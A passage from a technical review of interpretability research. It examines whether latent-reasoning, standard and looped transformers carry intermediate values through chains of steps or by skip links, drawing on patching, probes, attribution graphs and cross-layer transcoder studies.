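The swap at position 5 is the most useful result about skipping. The model still gives the original answer when position 5 holds a different problem's value, so the 22 must have reached the answer from earlier positions, and the later copies mostly go unused. Because the bridge state is readable at position 5, someone who relied on the lens or the probes could wrongly conclude that the 22 travels down a chain of six steps to the answer.

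It is uncertain how far this extends beyond one small model. Ding and colleagues trained three new CODI models on their stories about coloured balls, and all three answered accurately. Copying the cached values in layers 8 and 9 changed the answer in only 5% to 14% of cases, compared with nearly 90% in the original CODI model. Copying the whole cache worked in 87% to 91% of cases, but neither the latent part nor the prompt part was enough alone. Models trained with the same recipe can apparently carry the same kind of information by different routes.

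Ding and colleagues also found that cached values in their original model transferred much less well from a second story that shared only the intermediate number, or only the final answer, than from one that matched the whole intended calculation. So "position 3 holds 22" does not mean that the 22 could be moved into any other problem and used there.

### More hops, fewer visible values

Adding a fourth input, say 2, turns 39 into another bridge state and makes the answer $39 \times 2 + 1 = 79$, or 29 modulo 50. With three hops, Liang and Pan usually found both bridge states, one from early in the latent sequence and the other mainly at the closing marker. Patching results were consistent with this. When they corrupted either of the first two inputs, restoring the early latent positions helped most. Restoring the closing marker helped most for the third input, and restoring the answer position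 helped most for the last. In some training runs, however, they could read only the later bridge state.

With four or more hops, the last input still went straight to the answer, but usually only the final bridge state, or sometimes the last two, remained readable. In a five-hop problem, for instance, $s_4$ appeared early in the latent sequence and $s_5$ towards the end, with no clear sign of $s_2$ or $s_3$ there or at the input positions. The pattern was much the same with 31 hops.

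A shortage of latent steps doesn't seem to explain why the earlier values are missing. Six steps are too few for 31 hops at one hop per step, but varying the number of steps from 1 to 20 didn't reliably bring those values back, and neither did using between two and seven layers. Training mattered more. When Liang and Pan removed the term that pulls the student's vectors towards the teacher's, the late bridge states remained. When they also stopped training the shared network on the teacher's written steps, those states vanished.

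The model may never compute the missing values, or it may compute them in a form that the lens and a linear probe can't read. The patching results show that the latent steps carry some information about the earlier inputs, because restoring certain latent positions after corrupting an early input recovered some accuracy. The recovery was generally greater for later inputs. Nobody has identified what information about the earlier inputs the latent steps keep.

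### What the arithmetic allows a model to forget

Liang and Pan argue that the model does not need to keep early values because the task itself destroys information. If the next input is 10, the state $s$ becomes $10s + 1$ modulo 50. States 22 and 27 both become 21, because 221 and 271 each leave a remainder of 21 when divided by 50. The only possible results are 1, 11, 21, 31 and 41. Each has ten possible predecessors, and no later step can recover which one it was.

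If the next input is 3, nothing gets lost, since all 50 states lead to different results. In general, if $d$ is the greatest common divisor of the input $x$ and the modulus $m$, the step merges states in groups of $d$:

$$d = \gcd(x, m), \qquad \text{number of possible results} = \frac{m}{d}$$

Of the 49 possible inputs modulo 50, 20 keep all states distinct and 29 merge some of them. The chance that none of the last three inputs merges any states is $(20/49)^3$, or about 7%. A long problem therefore nearly always contains a recent merge, and the model can do fairly well with the last few inputs and a rough summary of everything before that merge.

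A prime modulus removes this opportunity because no input from 1 to $m-1$ shares a factor with $m$. Different states therefore stay different after every step, and the answer depends on the whole history. Liang and Pan found that accuracy fell sharply for the three prime moduli they tried, and with a modulus of 41 even the final bridge state was no longer readable.

Liang and Pan's accuracy figures, for rows of up to 32 numbers, allow a finer comparison than one between prime and composite moduli. Merging $d$ states into one erases $\log_2 d$ bits, and averaging this over all possible inputs gives a rough measure of how much information a typical step erases. The second and third columns below are calculated from the modulus, and the last two are Liang and Pan's results.

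| Modulus | Inputs that merge states | Bits erased per step, on average | CODI accuracy | Accuracy with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0% | 0 | 8.7% | 100% |
| 43 (prime) | 0% | 0 | 8.6% | 28.7% |
| 47 (prime) | 0% | 0 | 8.3% | 90.9% |
| 49 | 13% | 0.35 | 20.0% | 100% |
| 46 | 51% | 0.59 | 16.7% | 93.6% |
| 44 | 53% | 0.96 | 34.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 59% | 0.96 | 44.0% | 100% |
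| 45 | 45% | 1.07 | 67.1% | 100% |
| 42 | 71% | 1.33 | 66.4% | 100% |
| 48 | 66% | 1.38 | 91.1% | 100% |

CODI's accuracy almost always rises with the number of bits erased. The share of inputs that merge states predicts accuracy less well. Moduli 45 and 46 have similar shares, but CODI does far worse on modulus 46, where merges mostly join states in pairs. The compressibility argument fits these results better than a simple split between prime and composite moduli does.

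This result doesn't show that compression is specific to latent reasoning. An ordinary transformer that answers immediately, without latent steps, scores lower but ranks the moduli in nearly the same order, from 2.1% modulo 47 to 45.6% modulo 48. Forgetful tasks seem to be easier for any model that can't write down its work. The low score for written reasoning modulo 43 also suggests that a training run can fail for reasons unrelated to compressibility.

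A more serious problem is that the bridge states may be missing under prime moduli because the model mostly hasn't learned the task. Its accuracy is below 9%, so it may have no correct intermediate values to find. Its failure is compatible with the theory but doesn't show how a successful model would handle a task that doesn't compress. Testing that would require training a latent model that performs well on a prime modulus, perhaps a larger one, and looking for the full chain.

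To check that the result wasn't peculiar to modular arithmetic, Liang and Pan built a second task from eight fixed lookup tables, each of which maps every one of 50 states to another. Some tables keep all states distinct, while others merge some by sending them to the same state. In problems with two to four hops, the models formed the intermediate states whether or not any tables merged states. With seven or nine hops, only the last intermediate state stayed visible when some tables merged states, and no intermediate states stayed visible when all tables kept them distinct.

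The five-hop problems were borderline. The full sequence of intermediate values was visible when every table merged states, only the end of it was visible when some tables did, and nothing was reliably visible when none did. So the number of hops at which a latent chain breaks down depends on the task as well as the model.

### Known values in ordinary word problems

An experimenter who has a list of correct solutions can also follow intermediate values in less artificial problems. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applied the logit lens to the final vector of each latent step in Coconut and CODI models. In one problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword and 5 for a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps give 30, 40 and 70, which were the top-ranked tokens at three successive points in a Coconut model's latent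 sequence.

For each problem, Dilgren and Wiegreffe worked backwards from the answer and checked whether the numbers in a known solution appeared, in a workable order, among the ten top-ranked tokens at each position. They found a complete solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for a smaller share of wrong ones. With ten tokens per position, some matches could be accidental, especially for small round numbers, so they also tried a stricter method. They changed the prompt and checked whether the decoded values changed in the way a proposed step implied. This confirmed a line of reasoning for most correct answers and only a minority of wrong ones.

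Even the stricter method shows only that a value changes with the inputs, not that the answer depends on it. The idle copies of 22 would also pass this test. Some researchers go further and describe CODI's latent steps as a scratchpad. Testing that claim requires control models.

On logic tasks there may be no intermediate values to find. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned Coconut model on ProsQA, the graph task, favours the final answer from the first latent step, without tracking the concepts in between. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that their models rarely needed any latent steps there, and they recommend checking whether a model needs its latent steps before interpreting them.

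### Early steps as points of leverage

In the two-hop model, the early latent positions had by far the most influence. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar claim about Coconut and CODI models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and calls the early latent vectors "causal hubs". If the claim is right, the early vectors would be a good place to start looking for skip links in larger models.

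They edited an early vector in two ways, changing its direction but not its length. In one version, they turned it towards a latent vector from a similar training problem. In the other, they calculated which small change would most increase the probability of the correct answer and moved the vector that way.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
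| Turn an early vector towards a solved example | 21.5% |
| Move an early vector towards the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace the whole latent sequence with another problem's | 2.5% |

A small edit to one vector changed about twice as many answers as deleting all the vectors. This is good evidence that an early vector can steer the model, but poor evidence that the model normally stores something important there, because the edit adds outside information, most clearly in the version that aims at the correct answer.

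The deletions don't show that the early vectors matter more, either. Keeping the first vector reduced the share of changed answers only from 10.7% to 8.7%, so most of the modest dependence on latent vectors was on the others. Chang and colleagues would need matching edits to late vectors to show that early ones have more influence, but they report none.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that these vectors hold a problem's intermediate results. In the three-layer model, one early swap produced the other problem's answer in 70% to 90% of cases. Here, replacing the entire latent sequence with one from another problem changed one answer in forty, whereas replacing written reasoning in the same way changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the replacement latent sequence moved the model towards the other problem's answer in 48.3% of cases. They give no chance level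 for this figure. If it measures how often that answer became more likely, chance alone might produce about half. A simpler explanation is that the larger models get most of what they need from the prompt, as Ding and colleagues found in several 8-billion-parameter models.

Editing early vectors raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points on three sets of maths problems. The gains were consistent across models, but edits that gave early vectors no special role helped by similar amounts.

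### Do latent chains collapse because they contract?

Compressibility is a property of the task. A different account looks for the cause of collapse in how the model's own states move. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, treat the six latent states as points on a path and ask whether the path settles down or spreads out. They studied GPT-2 versions of Coconut and CODI on all 8,792 GSM8K problems. Their main measure compares the length of each move with the length of the one before:

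$$\lambda(t) = \log \frac{\lVert z_{t+1} - z_t \rVert}{\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert}$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent state at step $t$. The value is negative when the moves get shorter and positive when they get longer. It was negative throughout in CODI, which Duraipandian and colleagues describe as a stable attractor, a system that draws its states towards a fixed region. It had a sharp positive peak in the middle of the sequence in Coconut, which they describe as unstable and expanding.

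Intermediate values could be lost if latent states converge too quickly. If each step halved the distance between the latent states of two different problems, 1/32 of the original distance would remain after five steps, and a value that had distinguished the problems could become too faint to use. In a system that expanded too quickly, small errors would grow until they swamped the value.

But $\lambda$ doesn't measure the distance between problems. Suppose one path starts at 7 and another at 22, and both move by 4, then 2, then 1. The moves halve each time, so $\lambda$ is negative, yet the paths stay 15 apart and no information about their starting points is lost. Six states also give only four values of $\lambda$, which is weak evidence for a claim about where a system would eventually settle.

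Another result counts against a simple link between contraction and collapse. Duraipandian and colleagues also tested models trained with SIM-CoT, which ties each latent state to a written step so that the states don't all become alike. SIM-CoT removed Coconut's peak but made CODI contract even more strongly. If contraction caused collapse, a method designed to prevent collapse should have reduced contraction. Their paper is also inconsistent about whether contraction helps. The discussion associates correct CODI answers with shorter paths, but the appendix reports slightly longer paths for correct answers in both designs.

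In a separate experiment that comes closer to the right quantity, Duraipandian and colleagues added noise to the inputs of the SIM-CoT models and measured how far the latent states moved from their usual values. With small amounts of noise, the states moved further on problems the model got wrong. This suggests that the model's answers are less reliable when its latent states are more sensitive to noise, though harder problems could easily cause both the errors and the sensitivity.

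The multiply-and-add task could be used to test directly whether contraction destroys the early values. An experimenter could take pairs of problems with the same last number but different bridge states, and measure the distance between their latent states at each step. If contraction is responsible, the distance should shrink before the early values stop being readable, and shrink faster in models that fail on long problems. Comparing different moduli would help separate information the model loses from information the arithmetic has already erased.

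## Links between distant layers in a single forward pass

Information also skips layers in ordinary transformers without latent steps, during the single forward pass that produces each token. An early layer has a skip link to a late one if changing the early layer's output still affects the late layer when the outputs of the layers in between are held at their original values.

### What the layers in between do to a direction

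Suppose layer 2 writes a vector of length 1 in some direction, and layer 20 reads that direction. The layers in between can leave that vector unchanged, add more of it, or add its negative.

Information that an early layer writes to the residual stream weakens even if no later layer changes it. The stream tends to get longer as layers add to it, and normalisation scales it to a standard size before each layer reads it. If the stream's length is 10 at layer 2 and 100 at layer 20, a direction written with length 1 shrinks from a tenth of what a layer reads to a hundredth. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports this growth in an 18-layer research model at Anthropic, and earlier work found it in GPT-2 and two other model families. One conjecture is that the growth lets a model weaken old information without having to cancel it. But the model then has to amplify any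 information that later layers will use, by writing it again in several layers.

Amplification makes it harder to distinguish a skip from a chain. If layer 2 writes a direction and layers 5, 10 and 15 each detect it and add to it, layer 20 reads mostly what those three layers added. When an experimenter changes what layer 2 wrote but holds the three layers at their original outputs, the change reaches layer 20 only in diluted form. Layer 2 does have a direct link to layer 20, but most of the information passes through the layers between them.

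Attention heads can also reduce the model's support for a token. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the task about two people's names on GPT-2 medium. A head in layer 19 attends to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers whatever support earlier layers gave that name. This head had the largest direct effect on the output of any head in the model.

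### Direct contribution to the output

The cheapest measurement takes a single run. The logits come from the sum of everything the components wrote, so each component has its own term. Leaving out some details of the normalisation, component $c$ contributes

$$\text{contribution}_c = \frac{W_U\, o_c}{\sigma}$$

where $o_c$ is what the component wrote at the last position, $W_U$ turns vectors into logits, and $\sigma$ is the size of the whole stream. A large term for an early component means that it wrote something the output step can read without help from later layers.

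However, $\sigma$ depends on every component. Suppose two components write (3, 0) and (0, 4), and normalisation divides their sum by its length, 5. If the first number of the result is token A's score, that score is 0.6, and the formula attributes none of it to the second component. But deleting the second component reduces the length to 3 and raises A's score to 1.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, faced this problem with sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the smallest GPT-2 should continue with a number above 32. They used path patching, changing the start year to 01 only on the direct route from one component to the output, and subtracted the resulting logits from those of the ordinary run. Each run has its own normalisation, so the difference includes any change of scale. For the neurons they compared,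 the patterns matched those from the simple formula and only the magnitudes differed, so the formula was good enough to tell which years a neuron promoted, at least in this model.

Hanna and colleagues also separated each late MLP's direct effect from its effect through the MLPs above it. They measured performance as the probability the model gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the other years, and recorded how much this difference fell.

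| Component | Loss when only the direct route changes | Loss when only the routes through later MLPs change |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 has a direct link to the output that skips layers 9 to 11, but it has a larger effect through those layers, so measuring only direct contributions would understate its importance. It also receives the start year from attention heads as early as layer 5. Path patching kept the components in between at their original values, so it tested the links that skip layers 6 and 7.

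### Skipping a layer

An experimenter can find which later layers depend on an earlier one by deleting what the earlier layer added to the residual stream and measuring how much the later layers' outputs change. If the rest of the model recomputes after the deletion, the measured change is a total effect, which a chain through intermediate layers can inflate, as it can in the influence matrix.

A local version removes the layer's output from the input of each later layer separately and doesn't let the change spread. Let $u_\ell$ be what layer $\ell$ adds, and $f_m(x_m)$ what layer $m$ adds when it reads $x_m$. In outline, the local effect is

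$$\text{Local}(\ell \to m) = \frac{\lVert f_m(x_m - u_\ell) - f_m(x_m)\rVert}{\lVert f_m(x_m)\rVert}$$

This effect is direct because every layer between $\ell$ and $m$ keeps its original output. A 24-layer model has 276 such pairs of layers. Deleting the output only at earlier positions and measuring the change at later ones restricts the test to information that attention carries forward.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) applies layer skipping to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model changed later computation and predictions much less than skipping one in the first half. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models trained on protein sequences. In the largest model, which has 15 billion parameters, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on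 the layers after them.

Some of this decline comes from how the experiments work. An early layer has more layers above it to disturb, and the protein study plots each layer's largest effect on any later layer. A late layer can also affect the output directly without changing any other layer. Early layers aren't always important, since the protein models that don't process sequences strictly from left to right had another region of weak effects near the bottom of the stack.

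Training can change how much late layers build on early ones. *From Growing to Looping* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard 24-layer model with one grown during training by repeatedly duplicating its middle layers. The grown model relied more on its late layers. In measurements of local effects, each group of four layers in the grown model contained one that depended on a broad set of earlier layers, as if it were collecting their results. Models that reuse layers showed the same pattern. These local effects are better evidence of links between distant layers than total effects would be. But the experiment deletes a layer's entire output, which also changes the scale of the later layer's input, so it can't show what information is being collected.

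### How to build an attribution graph

Attribution graphs are the most expensive of these methods and the only one that tries to name what each link carries. They trace a single answer to a single prompt through features, which are learned units that often respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital". Ameisen and colleagues extract the features with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they train to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

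$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^{k}$$

Here $\hat y^{\,\ell}$ is the imitation of layer $\ell$'s MLP output, $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}$ is the matrix through which they write into layer $\ell$. A per-layer transcoder, the main alternative, keeps only the term with $k = \ell$. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises active features, so only a few of the millions of features are active on any token.

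Ameisen and colleagues then replace the MLPs with the transcoder. On a set of prompts that excluded easy cases, the largest version for the 18-layer model produced the same next token as the original half the time. To study a single prompt, they correct the remaining differences by adding the transcoder's errors in imitating the MLPs back in as constants, and by freezing the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their values from the real run. The result matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the steps are right.

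With those parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the prompt's tokens and from the errors. The contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the strength of the link between them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell\to t}\; W_{\text{enc},t}$$

The sum runs over the layers that $s$ writes to before $t$ reads. $J_{\ell\to t}$ maps each write to the layer and position of $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction that $t$ responds to. A direct link can therefore pass through any number of attention heads but no other feature. In Wang and colleagues' path patching, by contrast, direct paths could pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

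A graph built with frozen attention weights doesn't show why the model attends to particular tokens. When a text contains "Aunt Sally" and ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, continues with "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" directly to the answer, but omits the key step, in which an attention head attends to that "Sally" because the word before it is "Aunt".

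### A jump in the graph may be a chain in the model

In the real model, only layer 3 can write to the MLP output of layer 3. When the transcoder lets a layer-1 feature write there, it is predicting what layer 3 will compute.

Suppose such a feature in layer 1 has activation 2 and a link to a feature in layer 4. The terms in the sum for layers 1, 2 and 3 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, so the link has strength 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. It appears in the graph as one jump from layer 1 to layer 4, but only 0.2 of its strength comes from layer 1's own output. The other 1.4 represents computation that layers 2 and 3 did in the real model, perhaps in response to layer 1.

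Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of the 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder and with per-layer transcoders, and found that paths were shorter with the cross-layer one. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 links with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen features, which were collapsed into layer 1 features in the cross-layer graph.

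They regard this mostly as an advantage. Seven features that repeat one idea are tedious to read, and a per-layer graph that misses one of them has a gap in its path. Cross-layer graphs also explained the answers more completely on average. For one prompt, the cross-layer graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer graph 0.37 on a measure that rewards complete explanations. The researchers acknowledge a drawback in the Copenhagen example, though. The per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph showed none of this. If the real model works that way, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model got to "Denmark".

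*Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the problem concrete with a network whose workings are known because its designers set the weights by hand. The network has two layers and takes four inputs, each +1 or −1. It tests whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

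$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

The lower layer computes the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, and the upper layer computes the answer $i$ from them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on the 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any upper-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the answer, so a graph built from it would link the inputs directly to the answer, skipping the intermediate values. The per-layer transcoder was equally accurate but did recover the upper layer's step.

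The post attributes this to the training penalty. For a feature that writes to several layers, the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by concatenating its write vectors. Four writes of length 1 have a joint length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate features with one write each have a total length of 4. The penalty is therefore lower when one early feature predicts the later layers than when separate features represent what those layers do.

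It is less certain whether this happens on a large scale in language models. In the smallest GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers at every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top answer in cross-layer graphs came from the two lowest layers, whereas in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth. However, the two Gemma transcoders came from different projects, and merging features that really do repeat across layers into single early features would produce the same concentration.

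The most specific example is a passage of the MIT software licence that Gemma continues with "sell". The per-layer graph included late features that respond to lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and pushing them in the negative direction changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers found no matching features in the cross-layer graph, so the answer looked purely memorised there. They accept that this comparison is inconclusive, because the per-layer transcoder could have introduced a step that the model doesn't take.

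Readers of the post objected that the toy result may not matter if both accounts predict the same behaviour. One suggested trying inputs other than +1 and −1. With $a = 3$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the original network gives $e = 3$ and $i = 2$, a positive answer even though $c$ equals $d$. There is no reason to expect a lookup table fitted to 16 cases to make the same mistake. The reply was that this would be a useful but incomplete test, since two multiplication methods can agree on every input and still work differently. But a disagreement on new inputs would show that the transcoder had not learned the network's own steps.

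### Checks that tell a jump from a chain

Researchers usually validate a graph by changing a feature in the real model and checking whether the features it points to respond. This is a weak test of direct links. Ameisen and colleagues typically change a feature's writes over a range of layers and hold the MLP outputs in that range at the altered values, which means the experimenter inserts the middle layers' predicted response by hand. They point out that with attention frozen, such an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct link, and completely certain if the range extends to the layer where the target reads. The experiment does test the knock-on effects in later layers.

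Their broader checks give the least support to links between distant layers. Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. But when they disturbed the real model and its replacement in the same way, the responses were reasonably similar one layer later and diverged over subsequent layers.

The definition of a skip link suggests a stricter test, which is to change only what the early layer wrote, hold the real outputs of the middle layers at their original values, and check whether the later feature still responds. In the toy network, changing the inputs while holding $e$ to $h$ fixed leaves $i$ unchanged because the upper layer has no other input, so the apparent jump is false. The LessWrong post also recommends breaking the handoff between two layers. If the behaviour survives, the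 layers were probably repeating the same feature, and if it fails, the later layer depended on what the earlier one computed.

A quicker first check is to split a link's strength by the layers that the feature writes to, as in the example with 0.2 and 1.4. If most of the strength comes from writes to later layers, the link is a poor candidate for a real skip. The split alone can't prove whether a skip is real, because training may divide the writes between layers in more than one way.

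Changing the training penalty might reduce the problem. The post proposes adding up the individual lengths of the write vectors, so that four writes are penalized as much as four features. One reader who tried this on Qwen 3 models saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

### Two-hop questions without written steps

To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, unless it has memorised the combination. If it answers immediately, it has to do both lookups in order within one forward pass. If "Texas" first appears after the layers that look up capitals, a skip link can't help, because information in a forward pass only moves from earlier layers to later ones.

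Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing* examined this sentence in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph contained the chain from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to features that promote "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it uses the bridge state. The direct link is harder to interpret because the graph came from a cross-layer transcoder, so the link could be either a memorised association or part of the same chain collapsed into one step.

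Models don't seem to use more of their depth on questions with more hops. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports no evidence that the models it covers use later layers to combine intermediate results on many-hop questions. This is compatible with the Dallas result, because a model could complete two hops in its lower and middle layers but be unable to extend the chain to six.

### Architectures with learned links between layers

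Some recent architectures replace the plain running total of layer outputs with learned connections between distant layers, and the weights of these connections can appear to show where information goes. In Full AttnRes, each part of a layer receives a weighted mixture of the original embedding and all earlier outputs. *DepthBench* (2026) reports that the weights are largest between nearby layers but remain substantial over long distances, which it interprets as direct retrieval of earlier results. Hyper-Connections keeps several residual streams and mixes them at each layer, so an early output is repeatedly recombined with others before it reaches a distant layer.

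Like attention maps, these weights can misrepresent how much each output affects the receiving layer. A weight of 0.2 on an output vector of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.6 on one of length 5, unless the design first scales outputs to a common size. Even a large contribution may have no effect on what the receiving layer computes.

*ANCRe* (2026) provides somewhat stronger evidence that a learned pattern matters. Its learned connections favoured shortcuts from the first layer, but a model with a fixed shortcut from that layer did much worse. A new model trained from scratch with the learned connection weights frozen kept nearly all of the improvement. The pattern as a whole therefore helps training, but these results don't show which links a finished model uses or what they carry. Finding that out would require replacing what one connection delivers with the same layer's output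 from another prompt, while leaving the other connections unchanged.

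## Looped models, where a later pass sees only the current state

In Coconut and CODI, a late step can use attention to fetch what an early step left in the cache. Looped models, which apply one block of layers several times before producing a word, don't have this option in their plain form. If $h^{(t)}$ is the state after pass $t$ and $F$ is the block, then

$$h^{(t+1)} = F\big(h^{(t)}\big)$$

Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, made a looped model from a small 24-layer Qwen model by repeating its middle twelve layers. Attention in this model works between token positions within a pass, but not between passes. If pass 6 uses something that pass 2 computed, the states after passes 3, 4 and 5 must therefore contain it in some form. Holding any of those states fixed removes the dependence. The plain design thus rules out skip links between passes,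 and information that appears to skip passes is actually carried through the states in between.

The state contains one vector for every token position, which can hide this persistence. Suppose pass 2 writes the number 22 at the third position, and pass 6 copies it to the last position. Between those passes, the number stays in the third position's residual stream. An experimenter who probed only the last position would find no trace of it before pass 6.

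### Re-injected inputs and stored passes

Many looped models also feed an encoding of the prompt, $e$, into every pass:

$$h^{(t+1)} = F\big(h^{(t)}, e\big)$$

Shapiro's model re-injects the prompt at every pass because otherwise the states drift within a few passes into a range that the pretrained layers can't handle. Re-injection creates a skip link from the prompt to every pass. A later pass may be able to use the prompt to recompute what an earlier pass worked out, but the link doesn't carry the earlier pass's results.

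A model could also store the keys and values of earlier passes and let later passes attend to them. Later passes could then retrieve information directly from earlier ones, so an experimenter would have to control the stored keys and values as well as the state.

| Design | What each pass or step receives | How it can use a much earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | The current state | The result is still in the state |
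| Loop with re-injection | The current state and the encoded prompt | The result is still in the state, or the model works it out again |
| Loop that stores earlier passes | The current state and earlier keys and values | Attention can fetch it |
| Coconut or CODI | The latest latent state and the cache | Attention can fetch it |

### Erasing a value partway through

To test whether pass 6 uses something from pass 2, an experimenter can find the direction that carries the value, erase it from the state after pass 4, and let the model continue. If $d$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the erased state is

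$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

A value with many possible settings, such as a number from 0 to 49, usually occupies several directions, and the experimenter has to remove all of them. As with latent steps, it is more informative to swap in the value from another problem:

$$h' = h + P\,(h^{\text{donor}} - h)$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the chosen directions, and $h^{\text{donor}}$ is the state from the other problem.

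In a Coconut or CODI model, erasing a number from state 3 leaves intact any copy in the cache at the first latent position. But in a plain looped model, a later pass sees only the current state, so erasing the number at every position leaves no copy to read. If the model then fails to use the number later, and removing an equal amount in random directions does no harm, the later step depended on the number staying in the state.

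If the later step still works after the erasure, the model may not have needed the value, or it may have held the value in a form that the erasure missed. It may also have rebuilt the value from information about the prompt, which the state normally still contains. A probe after pass 5 would show whether the value was back, and erasing it after every remaining pass would stop the model from rebuilding it.

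### Content that every pass rebuilds

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) comes closest to this test. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, which runs 48 layers four times without re-injecting the prompt, and Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that re-injects the prompt into each of 16 passes through a four-layer core. Their lens is a linear map from the state at one layer to the state at a later one. They estimate it by averaging, over 1,000 passages, how small changes to the earlier state affect the later one.

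When the prompt asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable in Huginn by pass 2 or 3 and stayed readable through pass 16. The model seems to rely on the re-injected prompt to keep such an answer readable, rather than storing the answer early. When Wang and Reid cut off the re-injected prompt from pass 8 onwards in a set of similar tests, the correct answer fell from about 11th in the vocabulary to 2,749th within one pass, and then to around 40,000th, which is no better than chance.

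Swapping the re-injected prompt for one that differed by a single word changed the final output to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests, even when the swap came at pass 12. The old answer faded within about two passes, and the new one came close to the top within about four.

Cutting off the prompt is a harsh intervention, because the model never runs without a prompt in training. The swap is more natural, but the new prompt supplies a competing answer, so it doesn't show how long the old one would have lasted on its own. Together, the experiments are good evidence for Wang and Reid's conclusion that Huginn keeps recomputing these answers and has a memory of only about two passes. However, the answers were simple facts that Huginn can work out in a few passes. A result that takes ten passes to compute would be much harder to rebuild, and nobody has tested whether Huginn can hold one for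 longer.

Wang and Reid tracked the concept "Italy" in Ouro as the model processed a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. "Italy" was readable in the middle layers from pass 2 on, although the prompt never names it. The lens could carry the concept from the middle of a pass to its end, but not into the middle of the next pass. Ouro is trained to predict the next word from the state at the end of every pass. Wang and Reid therefore argue that each pass converts its content into a word-like form and the next pass derives the concept again.

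If an averaged linear map fails, the encoding changes between passes in a way the map can't capture, but the information may still be in the state. Pass 3 receives only that state, so either the state carried "Italy" in another form or pass 3 recomputed it from the clue about the boot.

Wang and Reid also report that erasing a concept in Ouro works only if they repeat the erasure in every remaining pass, because each pass tends to restore the original content. If erasing it in only one pass has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need the concept. The number of directions erased also matters, since in one of their experiments erasing one direction appeared to do nothing but erasing ten had an effect.

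### Passes that settle into a cycle

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models for up to 128 passes on GSM8K problems. In Huginn, a converted Llama model and a model called Parcae, each layer's output approached its own fixed point, so successive passes repeated the same cycle. The outputs of a smaller version of Ouro kept drifting. Within the first eight passes, all four models had similar attention patterns from one pass to the next. In each pass, most of them also repeated the stages an ordinary transformer goes through once, from mixing information between tokens to refining the prediction of the next word.

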